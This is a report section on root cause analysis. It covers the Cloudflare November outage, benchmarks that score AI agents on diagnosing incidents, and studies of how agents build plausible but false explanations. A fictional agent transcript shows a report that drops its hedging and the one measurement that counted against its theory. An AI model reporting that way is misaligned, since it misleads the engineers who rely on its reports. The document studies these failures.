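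| No fallback when the software read a bad file | Traffic would have continued, with less up-to-date bot detection |
| A proxy that dropped traffic when Bot Management failed | Requests would have passed with a default bot score |
| Instant distribution to the whole network | Only a small share of traffic would have failed before the change was reversed |

The entries about the fallback and the default score are based on Cloudflare's December plan, and the last entry is based on its 2026 *Code Orange* completion report. The other three are inferences from the mechanism. All six are engineering judgements, because nobody has replayed the outage with one condition removed.

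The conditions fit Cook's description well. Removing almost any one of them would have spared most customers, and each existed for a sensible reason. The limit saved memory and was more than three times what the product needed. The query's assumption had been correct until that morning. Instant distribution let Cloudflare respond quickly when attackers changed tactics.

The same bad file also produced two different symptoms. Customers on the newer version of the proxy got errors. On the older version, requests went through, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people. An investigator could reasonably have taken these for two separate faults.

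#### Why the engineers suspected an attack

At first, Cloudflare's engineers thought they were under attack. The permission change was spreading gradually through the database cluster. The query produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good one otherwise, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, which Cloudflare calls very unusual for an internal error.

Then Cloudflare's status page went down too. It ran on outside infrastructure and didn't depend on the company's network, so an internal fault shouldn't have affected it. The failure turned out to be a coincidence, but at the time engineers in the incident chat worried that the outage was another in a recent series of very large denial-of-service attacks, in which many hijacked machines flood a target with traffic.

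An attack explained what Cloudflare's engineers were seeing better than any internal fault they knew of, so the theory was reasonable, though wrong. Cloudflare releases software several times a day, so there is nearly always a recent change to suspect, and the database change made less than half an hour before the first errors looks like an obvious suspect only with hindsight.

The engineers also spent from 11:32 to 13:05 investigating a symptom, errors in the Workers KV storage service that seemed to be harming other products. They redirected traffic and limited some accounts, but Workers KV was failing because it depended on the broken proxy. At 13:05 they routed Workers KV around that proxy, which reduced the damage before they had established the cause. By 13:37 they were confident that the Bot Management file was the trigger, and at 14:30 they restored most traffic by distributing an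 older version of the file.

Expert engineers investigating their own systems needed about two hours to settle on the right explanation. People also build false accounts from partial evidence, so an agent's false diagnosis doesn't by itself show that a person would have done better. Finding out would require giving the agent and a person the same incident and the same evidence.

#### Several true answers to one question

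Accounts of this outage trace its cause back to different points. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors networks from outside, could tell from the error codes that servers were failing to process requests and that the network connections were working. For the root cause, its *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) cites Cloudflare's review and names a component failure in the bot management service.

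Cloudflare's own review went further back, to the permission change, and announced four remedies:

- stricter checks on configuration files that Cloudflare generates itself
- more switches for turning features off across the network
- safeguards to stop error reports from using up computing resources
- a review of how each part of the proxy behaves when it fails

Gradual distribution of configuration files was not among them. The review describes rapid distribution as critical, because attackers adapt quickly.

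On 5 December, a different configuration change, again distributed instantly, took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. In its recovery plan two weeks later, Cloudflare named instant distribution as the main thing the outages had in common and gradual rollout as the most important remedy. The 2026 completion report describes another shared failure, code that assumed its inputs would always be valid.

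All of these answers are true, and they lead to different repairs. In its November review, Cloudflare had already mentioned the condition it eventually considered most important, but as a useful feature of the product. It came to see the condition as a cause only after a second outage. An agent that diagnoses one incident at a time could not make that comparison unless somebody gave it the earlier reviews.

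Leveson's question about controls leads further, to why Cloudflare hadn't released configuration changes as carefully as it released software. It already released new software in stages, first to its employees and then to growing shares of its customers, and could reverse a bad release automatically. Cloudflare said in 2026 that doing the same for configuration had been possible but took each team considerable effort, so teams did it inconsistently. That is probably one of the most useful facts about the outage, and an agent might not find it even after reading every log from 18 November.

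### What a root cause is good for

Cook understates the case for naming a root cause, because responders in the middle of an outage need to know what to change first. At 13:37, "the bad file" was the answer Cloudflare's engineers needed, and discussing all six conditions would have delayed the repair.

Root cause analysis also suits faults that repeat. If one in five items from a production line fails inspection, engineers can change the suspected cause and count how many items fail afterwards. They can run the same kind of test on a service that runs out of memory every Tuesday. Hollnagel and Speziali describe the method as very efficient and fairly robust because it simply traces causes backwards, but they add that this simplicity severely limits what it can find.

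The Swedish nuclear inspectorate, which commissioned the study, judged that most of the incidents its industry investigates don't require the most powerful methods. Before choosing a method, it suggested asking whether something similar has happened before, whether staff had a procedure ready and quickly got the situation under control, whether the trouble stayed within one part of the system, and whether the consequences were in proportion to the event that started it. A full disk on a test server would easily qualify for a simpler method. Cloudflare's outage would fail most of these tests, since a routine permission change disrupted websites around the world. An agent could answer several of the questions from past incident records, which might be a sensible way to decide which diagnoses need a closer look.

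A list of twenty factors can also weaken accountability by leaving everyone slightly responsible and nobody obliged to act. When Cloudflare named its own database change as the cause, it made clear that its customers were not at fault and that no attacker had broken in. Resilience engineers could accept the need for accountability and still reject blame, because a company can make someone responsible for each repair without claiming that the person caused the accident.

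Fixing a root cause does not necessarily prevent the failure from happening again. Hollnagel and Speziali quote a definition of a root cause as the factor whose correction would prevent recurrence, and object that the same effect can usually come about in other ways. The two Cloudflare outages, for example, had different triggers and involved different code, so correcting the November query could not have prevented the December outage.

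### Ranking the factors

If a long list of contributing factors gives engineers no direction, they can rank the factors by which are most worth changing. For example, Cloudflare had many possible repairs after its second outage, and it put gradual rollout first.

Such a ranking, however, is based on forecasts rather than causation. If all six conditions were necessary in November, the outage is no reason to put one above another. The order has to come from estimates of how often each condition will contribute to future incidents, how much harm those incidents would do, and how much work the repair would take. Correcting the query might take an hour and would prevent one kind of failure, while gradual rollout took months and guards against many bad changes, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

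The value of one repair also depends on the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gradual rollout would stop 80% of outages from bad configuration and better file checks would stop 70%. If the two work independently, together they would stop 94%, because the checks would catch 70% of the 20% that the rollout misses. The checks would add 70 percentage points at a company that has neither repair, but only 14 at one that already has gradual rollout. Ranking repairs by their separate scores would put these two close together at the top and overstate what the second one adds.

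Repairs have downsides that are easy to leave out. Cook warns that remedies after an accident usually make a system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail. Cloudflare built a new component, Snapstone, to release configuration changes gradually, and a fault in Snapstone could now affect many products. Gradual release may also give attackers a little more time. Both downsides are probably worth accepting to avoid a global outage, but the ranking should include them.

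The Swedish investigators who stopped at preventable causes were in effect ranking causes by practicality before they had finished looking for them. If Cloudflare's engineers had considered only what they could fix within a week, they might never have listed instant distribution. Engineers can avoid this by listing the factors before ranking them. They can also present the ranking as a judgement about the future that new incidents may overturn.

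### Whether broader reviews prevent more incidents

Direct evidence that multi-factor reviews prevent more incidents is weak. Hollnagel and Speziali sort investigation methods by the type of system they suit, not by whether organisations that use them have fewer accidents. The studies of manuals, investigators and the Swedish hospital death describe how people select causes, but they can't show what would have happened if those people had selected others.

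Long-run safety records don't show whether investigators stop too early. Dien and colleagues report in *Accident investigation* that industrial safety has levelled off, with annual figures varying only slightly for several years. This could mean that investigators do keep stopping too early, or that industries have already made the easy improvements and better investigations would add little.

Cloudflare says that the work it finished in 2026 would have prevented both of its outages. This is plausible, because gradual rollout, a fallback file and a safe default would each have limited the damage. But the company is assessing its own work, and its record since then is too short to confirm the claim. Cloudflare described the November outage as its worst since 2019. If failures of that size happen at random about once every six years, the chance of a year without one is about 85% even if nothing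 has improved. Even a better record wouldn't show that the style of review was responsible, because the changes also followed two outages and a company-wide decision to put the work ahead of everything else.

A large company could test whether broader reviews prevent more repeat incidents than short root cause analyses by randomly assigning incidents to one or the other and counting how many recur. If 10% normally recur and broader reviews reduce this to 7%, the company would need about 1,350 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few companies have that many serious incidents, so the trial would consist mostly of minor ones, where a broader review probably helps least. Repairs would also affect both groups, because a change such as gradual rollout, introduced after one incident, protects against many others.

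## How often agents name the right cause in benchmarks

The makers of a benchmark decide the correct cause of each incident in advance, then count how often each agent's answer matches it. Scores published in 2026 range from 0 to 100%, partly because the models differ. The software around the model, the choice of incidents and the scoring rule can each change a score by tens of points.

### What OpenRCA counts as correct

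Recorded scores on OpenRCA, the collection of 335 failures that Kim and colleagues studied, go back to January 2025. To build the collection, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*OpenRCA*, 2025) started with 1,753 failure records from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, all taken from an annual contest for automated operations tools. They cut down the larger sets, leaving 412 records, and three experienced engineers then checked whether the telemetry for each failure pointed to the recorded cause. The records that passed covered 51 telecom failures, 136 from the bank and 148 from the market.

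Each question gives the agent a half-hour window and the number of failures in it. In one question, the online market had a single failure between 09:00 and 09:30 on 20 March 2022, and the agent must name the component responsible and the reason it failed. The correct component is a copy of the shipping service, and the reason is a heavy load of disk reads. Questions can request any of the seven possible combinations of component, start time and reason. An answer gets one point if every requested element matches the label and zero otherwise.

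The all-or-nothing rule is less strict than it sounds, because three of the seven combinations contain only one element. An agent can therefore "solve" some failures just by naming the minute they began. The prompt also lists every possible component and reason, so the researchers don't have to judge differences in wording, but this makes diagnosis a multiple-choice question. The telecom failures have only five different reasons, so blind guessing would get about one in five of the reason-only questions right. If a question also asks for the component, there are 15 components and therefore 75 possible pairs, so a blind guess would nearly always fail. No question asks for the propagation path, which a successor, OpenRCA 2.0, adds.

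### Better models and better software

The best agent at publication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet running in the researchers' RCA-agent software, solved 11.3% of the failures. RCA-agent searches the data by writing code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports scores for three later models, each averaged over three runs in the researchers' software.

| Model | Failures solved |
|---|---|
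| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% |

The agent software came from the same researchers throughout, so most of the rise probably reflects better models. Opus 4.6 fully solved 117 of the 335 failures (34.9%) and got nothing right in 136. Anthropic describes every case as requiring the component, the start time and the reason, but many of Xu and colleagues' questions ask for only one or two of these, so a failure could count as solved without a complete diagnosis. Anthropic also calls the benchmark a simplified proxy that doesn't heavily test reasoning across long chains of services. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026, and Anthropic's newer models would probably score higher.

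Changing the software around the model can matter as much as changing the model, and the effect isn't always positive. On the leaderboard on Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) page, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 11.3% in RCA-agent and 5.4% when it only read a sample of telemetry that engineers had picked out as useful. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse in RCA-agent, scoring 2.7% against 7.2%. RCA-agent works by writing code, which only helps a model that can recover when its code fails.

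*From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) compares RCA-agent with Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, using GPT-5.5 in both. Codex's top answer was right for 54.5% of telecom failures and 57.1% of bank failures, compared with 36.4% and 35.7% for RCA-agent. Both scored 23.2% on market failures. The test used only the later failures from each system, and the telecom percentages suggest a set of just 11, of which RCA-agent solved four and Codex six. The gap is more convincing on a separate benchmark, RCAEval, where RCA-agent was right in 0 to 6% of cases and Codex in 44 to 67%, depending on the application. RCA-agent's designers built it for OpenRCA's data, which may be why it did so badly on RCAEval.

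Specialised software can do better still. *EviRCA* (2026) describes a system that condenses raw telemetry into short "evidence cards" before the model starts to reason. The system solved 62.7% of the telecom failures, while RCA-agent solved 11.8% with the same model.

Some of these gains come from knowledge that people supply. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), the strongest earlier system used DeepSeek-V3, a much older model than Opus 4.6. Its scores on the three datasets amount to about 130 of the 335 failures, more than Opus 4.6 solved in RCA-agent. Without its knowledge base, the system solved about 40. A company could reasonably build a knowledge base for its own agent, but it should expect less help with failures that the knowledge base doesn't cover.

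An overall score can also hide which systems an agent diagnoses well. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, audited OpenRCA and two other families of benchmarks, covering 11 systems. They warn engineers not to assume that the overall winner is the best choice for their own system. The switch to Codex, for example, would have helped the bank but not the online market.

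### How a scoring rule shapes the answer

*ITBench-AA* (2026), from IBM and the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis, runs every model with the same agent software, so its scores compare models more directly. IBM supplied the 59 incidents, which all take place on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. The organisers keep 19 of them private, which makes it less likely that a model has seen the answers in training. Each model attempts each incident three times, with up to 100 turns per attempt to search saved alerts, logs, metrics and traces. It then submits a list of the Kubernetes entities it thinks caused the incident. In one public example, a website's front end fails because a network policy is blocking its traffic, and the correct list contains only that policy.

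The list scores zero if it leaves out any cause in IBM's answer key. Otherwise, its score is the share of listed entities that are in the key.

| Causes in the answer key | Agent's list | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| A | A, B, C | 1/3 |
| A | B | 0 |
| A, B | A | 0 |
| A, B | A, B, C | 2/3 |

When ITBench-AA launched in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. In late November, Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, had GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. One incident is worth 1.7 points, so the top two are practically tied.

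GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol but isn't in the top three. It took the fewest turns of any model, an average of 12.9 per incident. Yet it has a perfect score on *RCA Bench*, a test by the monitoring company Edge Delta in which agents look for the code change that caused an incident. Fifteen other models score above 95% on that test. Finding a faulty code change may be easier for current models than finding every responsible entity in a Kubernetes incident, and Edge Delta also gives partial credit for some incomplete answers.

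ITBench-AA's rule discourages agents from listing extra causes. Suppose the key contains one cause, and an agent gives delivery-price a 50% chance of being it, the courier 30% and the database 20%. Naming delivery-price alone earns 0.5 points on average. Adding the courier raises the chance of including the right answer to 80% but halves the score for a correct answer, so the average falls to 0.4. Naming all three earns a third of a point. In general, the expected score of a list is the average of the probabilities on it, which can't be higher than the largest one. So the agent should always name only the cause to which it gives the highest probability.

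The calculation changes if there may be several causes. Suppose the agent is certain of one cause and assigns probability *q* to the key also containing a second. Leaving the second out scores 1 − *q* on average. Including it scores 1 if it is in the key and one half if it isn't, which averages (1 + *q*)/2. Including it therefore raises the average score only if *q* is more than one third.

But *q* is the probability that IBM listed the second entity, not that the entity contributed to the incident. Suppose the answer key for the online shop's outage contained only the delivery-price service. An agent that also named checkout, whose repeated requests tripled the load, and the service that issues discount codes would get one third of a point, the same as an agent that named delivery-price and two services that had nothing to do with the outage. Developers who tune their agents to do well under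 this rule will teach them to leave out contributing factors that an incident review needs.

Artificial Analysis and IBM say that some models lose points this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 turns per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 and scored 46%. Models that investigate longer tend to add symptoms, or the tool that injected the fault, to their lists of causes. Under Halpern's definition that tool is a cause, because nothing would have broken without it. Leaving it out of the answer key is a judgment call, though a sensible one, because no real company has such a tool to blame.

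The rule also makes the average hard to interpret. An agent that always found the single cause but added one wrong entity would score 50%. So would an agent that was exactly right half the time and completely wrong otherwise. An engineer might well prefer the first agent, because checking one extra entity usually takes less time than starting again after a false diagnosis.

Researchers at IBM and UC Berkeley scored agents on the original ITBench by recall, the share of true causes that appear in the answer, because site reliability engineers prefer it to a measure that also penalises extra answers. They limited each answer to between three and five entities. Gemini-3-Flash averaged 75.5%. The study used different agent software from the ITBench-AA leaderboard, so the results aren't directly comparable, but this figure would give a manager a different impression of the technology.

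### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can name the right cause without having good grounds for it. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether agents had such grounds. They introduced 57 kinds of fault into two test applications, an online shop with 11 microservices and a train-ticket site with 41. After confirming that each fault had produced its intended symptoms, they saved the responses of 12 diagnostic tools. Each agent chooses its own queries and receives the saved responses, so all agents investigate the same failures. For each of the 754 incidents, the researchers also recorded which facts an investigator would need to establish, and allowed for different ways of establishing them.

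The test covered eleven models, none of them from late 2026. To be correct, an answer had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on the shop, with 78%, and GPT-5 was the most accurate on the ticket site, with 68%. On the shop, every model found the component more often than the type of fault. On the ticket site, models sometimes identified the type of fault but not the component, because a database failure often appears in the logs of whichever application was using the database. Qwen3.5-Plus identified the type of fault in 79% of incidents there but the component in only 67%.

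GPT-5 was right in 68% of incidents on each application, but in 33% of the shop's incidents and 29% of the ticket site's, it gave the right answer without collecting all the necessary evidence. Nearly half of its correct diagnoses therefore had gaps in their evidence. To check whether they had overlooked other valid routes to the answer, the researchers read 100 such transcripts from three models and judged that 95 had real gaps. In 73 of them, the agent stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it back to the setting or component responsible.

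In one incident, the response time of the shop's product catalogue rose from 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the code without opening the code, which contained an instruction to wait three seconds. Wang and colleagues had given it a list of possible fault types that included artificial delays. An engineer at a real company has no such list, and would have to read the code before changing it anyway.

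Changing the agent software affected the completeness of the evidence more than the accuracy of the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 in five kinds of agent with the same limit on tool calls. Accuracy on the ticket site ranged from 55 to 67%, while the share of investigations with complete evidence ranged from 36 to 81%. Codex was best on both measures. A company that compared these agents only on accuracy would miss most of the difference between them, which an engineer checking a diagnosis would quickly notice.

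### When a wrong cause resembles the right one

A program can easily check a diagnosis given as a label, but agents usually write theirs in prose. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) built *CloudIR-Bench* from 950 incident reports published by Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed sentences that gave away the cause, showed eight models the title and a short summary of each incident, and asked for the root cause. The models had no telemetry or tools, so the benchmark doesn't test how well an agent investigates.

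Tran and colleagues first scored the answers by their similarity to the companies' explanations. One of their measures, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words are in between. Suppose the correct explanation of the shop's outage is "Checkout failed because delivery-price ran out of memory", and two models answer as follows.

- "Checkout failed because delivery-price lost its network connection."
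- "The shipping-cost service exhausted its RAM, so customers could not pay."

The answer about the network is wrong but scores 50% because it shares four of its eight words with the correct explanation. The answer about RAM scores zero even though it is right. BERTScore, a more sophisticated measure, uses a language model to compare meanings instead of exact words, so it would match "RAM" with "memory". But it would still give credit for correctly describing the symptom.

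In July 2022, Google's customers couldn't attach files to support requests because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. One model's answer named a fault in the "backend service, API, or database" instead, but it still scored highly because it repeated the incident summary's words about users and file uploads. Tran and colleagues point out that companies often describe causes in the form "A due to B". A model can copy A, the symptom, from the summary and then invent B.

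They also checked 375 explanations from three of the models by hand and found 99 correct, or 26.4%. Only seven of those matched the company's explanation precisely. Yet the average BERTScores for root causes were between 77 and 82 out of 100 for all eight models on all five companies' reports, so a score of 80 does not mean that 80% of the explanations were correct.

The 26.4% figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the manual check used GPT-4.1 and two smaller open models, and because a summary of symptoms often can't reveal the cause. For example, failed file uploads alone don't show whether the fault is in a load balancer or a database. The sensible answer in such a case is that the evidence is insufficient, but the three models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases.

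### Whether the evidence contains the answer

OpenRCA may have the same problem despite its engineers' checks. In *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis*, Traversal describes three of the bank's failures and says the telemetry doesn't lead to the labelled cause.

- The label for one failure is high memory use on a database server at 14:57. The server's memory was about 98% full before, during and after that time.
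- Another label is high disk use on a web server. Thirteen components behaved abnormally, and many of them looked worse than the web server.
- A third label is high processor load on one of two similar components. The two showed nearly identical patterns, and the labelled one responded faster during the incident.

Traversal sells diagnostic agents and uses the article to promote its design, so it has an interest in showing that a general-purpose model's high score on OpenRCA means little. But the dataset is public, so anyone can check the three cases. If Traversal describes them correctly, an agent could get these labels right only by luck or by knowing how the benchmark's makers tend to label failures.

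Three cases are less than 1% of the benchmark, and Traversal doesn't estimate how many others have the same flaw. The flaw would have to be very common to explain the low scores. If 10% of the failures were impossible to solve, Opus 4.6's score of 34.9% would become about 39% on the rest. EviRCA's score of 62.7% on the telecom failures also suggests that most of those contain usable evidence.

Xu and colleagues' check was weaker than it may sound, because their engineers were verifying recorded causes, and finding support for a known answer is easier than picking it out of 13 suspicious components. A better check would be to give the telemetry to engineers who hadn't seen the recorded causes and count how often they identified the same ones.

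Traversal's broader complaint is that OpenRCA lacks records of deployments and configuration changes, which often distinguish one possible cause from another. This is a fair complaint, since Cloudflare's engineers could eventually trace their November outage to a permission change because they had a record of it. An agent with only metrics, logs and traces might have stopped at the oversized file. But the missing records make OpenRCA harder in this respect than real work, so their absence is no reason to expect agents that have them to do worse than they did on OpenRCA.

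### What the answer keys leave out

Researchers who inject faults decide how often each kind occurs, and the overall score depends on that choice. In Cloud-OpsBench, GPT-5 solved 88% of the ticket site's easy incidents, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. The hard incidents were performance problems, such as a slow network, in which every service could still appear healthy. If half of a company's incidents were like that, the same agent would find the right cause about 44% of the time, instead of its overall 68%. Some other models did better on the hard incidents, but the best solved only 29%. A company that knows its own mix of incidents can learn more from the scores for each difficulty level than from the overall score.

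The faults in Wang and colleagues' Cloud-OpsBench also occur one at a time, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can recognise a combination of causes like the one behind the shop's outage. That outage needed a low memory limit, a burst of traffic and repeated requests. ITBench-AA allows several causes, but each must be an independent Kubernetes entity, so a human decision can't be one of them.

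Benchmarks built from reports of real incidents avoid artificial faults, but someone still has to choose which cause counts as correct. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their reference answers reflect what companies chose to publish and may not include every factor. If CloudIR-Bench had included Cloudflare, the reference answer for the November outage would have been the permission change. An agent that blamed instant distribution to the whole network would have been marked wrong, although a month later Cloudflare considered instant distribution the most important weakness to fix.

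Making labels reliable also removes the incidents where partial observability matters most. Xu and colleagues discarded failures when their engineers couldn't find the cause in the telemetry. Wang and colleagues kept only incidents in which their tools could reveal every required fact. These are sound decisions for a benchmark that needs a known cause for each incident, since an unanswerable question would penalise every agent. But they mean the agents are never tested on incidents where the right answer is that two causes fit the evidence equally well.

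The scoring rules also give agents no reason to decline to answer. In all three of the benchmarks that compare labels, declining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right is worth making. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, an agent with a probability *p* of being right would gain *p* − (1 − *p*) on average by answering, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. Engineers have good reason to want such a test, because a false diagnosis can take up more of their time than no diagnosis.

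None of the four main benchmarks reports how well engineers do on the same incidents. Opus 4.6's 34.9% on OpenRCA would be impressive if experienced engineers solved 40% of the failures from the same files, but poor if they solved 90%. Without a human baseline, the scores can show which agent is better on a given set of incidents, but not whether any agent is good enough to replace a person's first hour of investigation.

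Cloud-OpsBench would make it fairly easy to compare engineers with agents, because both would get the same saved responses. A hundred incidents at half an hour each would take 50 hours of engineers' time. The engineers would need to be familiar with the ticket site before they started, because people on call usually work on systems they know, and a test on an unfamiliar one would underestimate their ability.

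## How agents arrive at plausible but false explanations

A benchmark score counts an agent's wrong answers but doesn't show how the agent reached them, so several research groups have examined agent transcripts. In many failed investigations, the agent misread the relevant data or stopped before reaching it. The resulting explanation can be false even when every log line it cites is real.

### How a misreading reaches the report

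Suppose another agent investigates the outage at the fictional shop. As before, delivery-price has run out of memory, and the courier company's service is working normally. This table shows a shortened version of the agent's transcript, which is also fictional.

| Step | What the query returned | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checkout's calls to delivery-price time out after 2 seconds | "Delivery-price is probably waiting for the courier." |
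| 2 | The courier answers in 150 milliseconds but is getting 90% fewer requests than usual | "The courier is dropping most of our requests." |
| 3 | A search for "timeout" finds 212 log lines since 19:03 | "This confirms that the courier is failing." |
| 4 | Delivery-price has run out of memory and restarted 14 times | "Requests waiting for the courier filled the memory." |
| 5 | No query; the agent writes its report | "The courier's service failed at 19:03. Waiting requests exhausted delivery-price's memory, so checkout timed out." |

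The first guess is reasonable because delivery-price depends on the courier. At step 2, the agent wrongly blames the courier for the drop in requests. The courier got fewer requests because delivery-price kept crashing before it could send them. Step 3 adds no evidence, because the same timeouts would appear under either explanation. At step 4, the agent finds the true cause but treats it as an effect of the supposed courier fault. It could have tested its theory by checking whether delivery-price ever sent the missing requests.

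The final report no longer includes the word "probably" or the courier's normal response time, the one measurement that counted against the theory. An engineer who checks the report will find the timeouts and restarts in the logs, and may spend the next hour on the phone to the courier.

### Which mistakes are most common

Kim and colleagues ran five models inside RCA-agent on all 335 OpenRCA failures, for a total of 1,675 runs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully solved only 12.5% of the failures.

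The runs averaged 11 steps, too many for people to read in full, so the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Code look for mistakes in two passes. In the first pass, Claude Code described what had gone wrong in its own words, and the researchers merged these descriptions into 12 types of mistake. In the second, it answered a yes-or-no question about each type, such as whether the agent had skipped a relevant metric or component. People checked its classifications. One run could contain several mistakes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

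| Mistake | Share of all runs | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Misread what the data meant | 71.2% | 66.9–79.5% |
| Skipped relevant metrics or components | 63.9% | 53.7–73.5% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2–45.4% |
| Wrote code that failed | 27.2% | 1.8–65.5% |
| Relied on one type of telemetry | 26.9% | 12.2–39.3% |
| Examined the wrong time window | 23.3% | 14.0–33.9% |
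| Accepted a finding without a second source | 18.6% | 11.9–35.4% |

In the most common mistake, the agent interprets the data in a way that sounds coherent but doesn't match the values, as the shop's agent did at step 2. In the second most common, the agent often focuses on one kind of data and ignores others. It might study processor load and never query the network, although its prompt listed both. Some of the other mistakes are easier to fix. For example, when agents chose the wrong time window, it was usually because they confused time zones, which a company can prevent by converting the timestamps in advance.

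These figures show how common each mistake is, but not how likely it is to cause a wrong diagnosis. Kim and colleagues did not compare correct runs with incorrect ones, and an agent can misread one metric and still name the right cause.

#### Why warnings did not help

Kim and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on 70 of the bank's failures, using Claude Sonnet 4, the least accurate of the five models. The first change made the agent write down a hypothesis for every category of metric. The agent then considered categories it had been ignoring, such as memory, but misread the data about as often as before. The second change described the common mistakes and told the agent to avoid them. The agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning but still made the same mistakes.

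Warning an agent against misreading data helps only if the agent can tell when it is misreading. Nothing at step 2 would have alerted the shop's agent. Kim and colleagues conclude that the problem is structural and that refining the prompt further will not solve it, but they tested only two prompts on one weak model, which is too little evidence to establish this.

Changing what the agents share with each other did more. RCA-agent's reasoning agent sees only summaries from its coding agent, so it can't tell when the code doesn't do what it asked for. With GPT-5 mini, this happened in about a quarter of steps. Kim and colleagues made the coding agent return its code and full output, including error messages, and gave it the reasoning agent's whole analysis. Communication mistakes fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4. Runs also took 22% less time because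 the agents needed fewer steps.

Better communication may also have improved the diagnoses, but the numbers are small. Out of 41 bank failures, GPT-5 mini's correct diagnoses rose from zero to two, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from one to three, and Solar Pro 2's from two to three.

### Which mistakes predict a wrong answer

Riddell and colleagues wanted to study a model's reasoning without having it write code or coordinate several agents. They gave each model a list of alerts, a map of the system's components, and simple tools for exploring the map. They ran six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 300 faults from two test systems, 48,000 runs in total. Each model had to submit three ranked hypotheses.

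The models were small or old by late 2026. The largest, Command R+, dates from 2024, and the smallest has 3 billion parameters. The best of them, Qwen 3 32B, named the right component and type of fault in its first hypothesis in at most 31% of runs on the easier system and 3.5% on the harder one. A company can learn little about a current agent from those rates, but the link between particular mistakes and wrong answers may be more likely to apply to newer models.

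To find that link, Riddell and colleagues read 170 outputs and listed 16 kinds of reasoning failure, which fall into three groups.

- **General failures** could occur in any subject, such as inventing evidence or putting events in the wrong order.
- **Diagnostic failures** come from misunderstanding computer systems, such as blaming the component that reported a symptom.
- **Procedural failures** concern how the agent runs its investigation, such as treating an imagined query result as real.

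GPT-5 then searched 3,073 transcripts for all 16. Transcripts contained about five failures on average, and four kinds were the clearest signs of a wrong answer:

- anchoring, or settling on one hypothesis early and neglecting the others
- stalling, or repeating plans and arguments without making progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- failing to update, or keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts

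When one of these was present, a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points less likely, a relative drop of at least 45%. The shop's agent anchored on the courier and then failed to update its diagnosis when it found the memory shortage. These figures are correlations, and a hard incident could cause both stalling and a wrong answer. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in newer agents. In one agent design, failed runs averaged 51 rounds of queries and successful ones 43, so engineers may have reason to check a diagnosis more carefully after a long investigation.

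#### A possible path is not the actual path

Riddell and colleagues also checked whether the propagation path in each hypothesis existed on the map of the system. When investigating the harder system step by step, Llama 3.3 gave a first hypothesis with a possible path in 54% of runs but named the right component and type of fault in 0.3%.

A path on the map shows only that a fault could have spread that way. The shop's agent had such a path too, because checkout does depend on delivery-price, which depends on the courier. Microservices have so many connections that an agent can usually find a path from almost any suspected cause to the symptom. A reader who knows the system will recognise each connection, which makes the explanation more convincing but no more likely to be true.

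#### What happened when the agents lost some of their evidence

Riddell and colleagues repeated their tests, removing one type of telemetry at a time. Without metrics, the models were worse at locating the faulty component, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, they were worse at identifying the type of fault, by up to 13 points. This makes sense because a metric shows where something is abnormal, while a log message often describes what went wrong.

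Removing traces often improved the results. The share of hypotheses with a possible path rose by up to 28 percentage points, and the share that were correct rose by about 6 at most. The many noisy trace alerts buried rarer but more useful signals. They also led the models to focus on which service had called which and overlook other connections, such as two services running on the same machine.

The result shows that extra data can make a diagnosis worse if the agent can't tell which parts matter. It is not a good reason to withhold traces from a current agent, because the models in the study couldn't query the traces and instead saw alerts that a statistical detector had extracted from them.

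### Right names with wrong explanations

An agent can also name the right component but give a false account of how it caused the symptom. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to know the true propagation path, which most benchmarks don't record.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, trace each failure forwards from its cause. An investigator has to reason backwards from a symptom that may have many causes. The researchers know which component they broke, so they can start there and check, one step at a time, which components the fault affected until they reach the symptom. They call this forward verification and used it to label 500 failures. In the shop, they would halve the memory limit themselves, confirm that delivery-price then restarts, and confirm that the restarts cause checkout's timeouts.

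According to lincyaw, the account that published a 500-case version of the data, the selection process dropped candidate cases whose causal graphs contained a loop. The benchmark may therefore provide little evidence about feedback failures like Slack's.

Fang and colleagues tested 11 models and report three averages.

| What the agent achieved | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Named exactly the right set of causes | 20.7% |
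| Named at least one correct service | 76.0% |
| Named a correct service and connected it to the symptom by a verified path | 61.5% |

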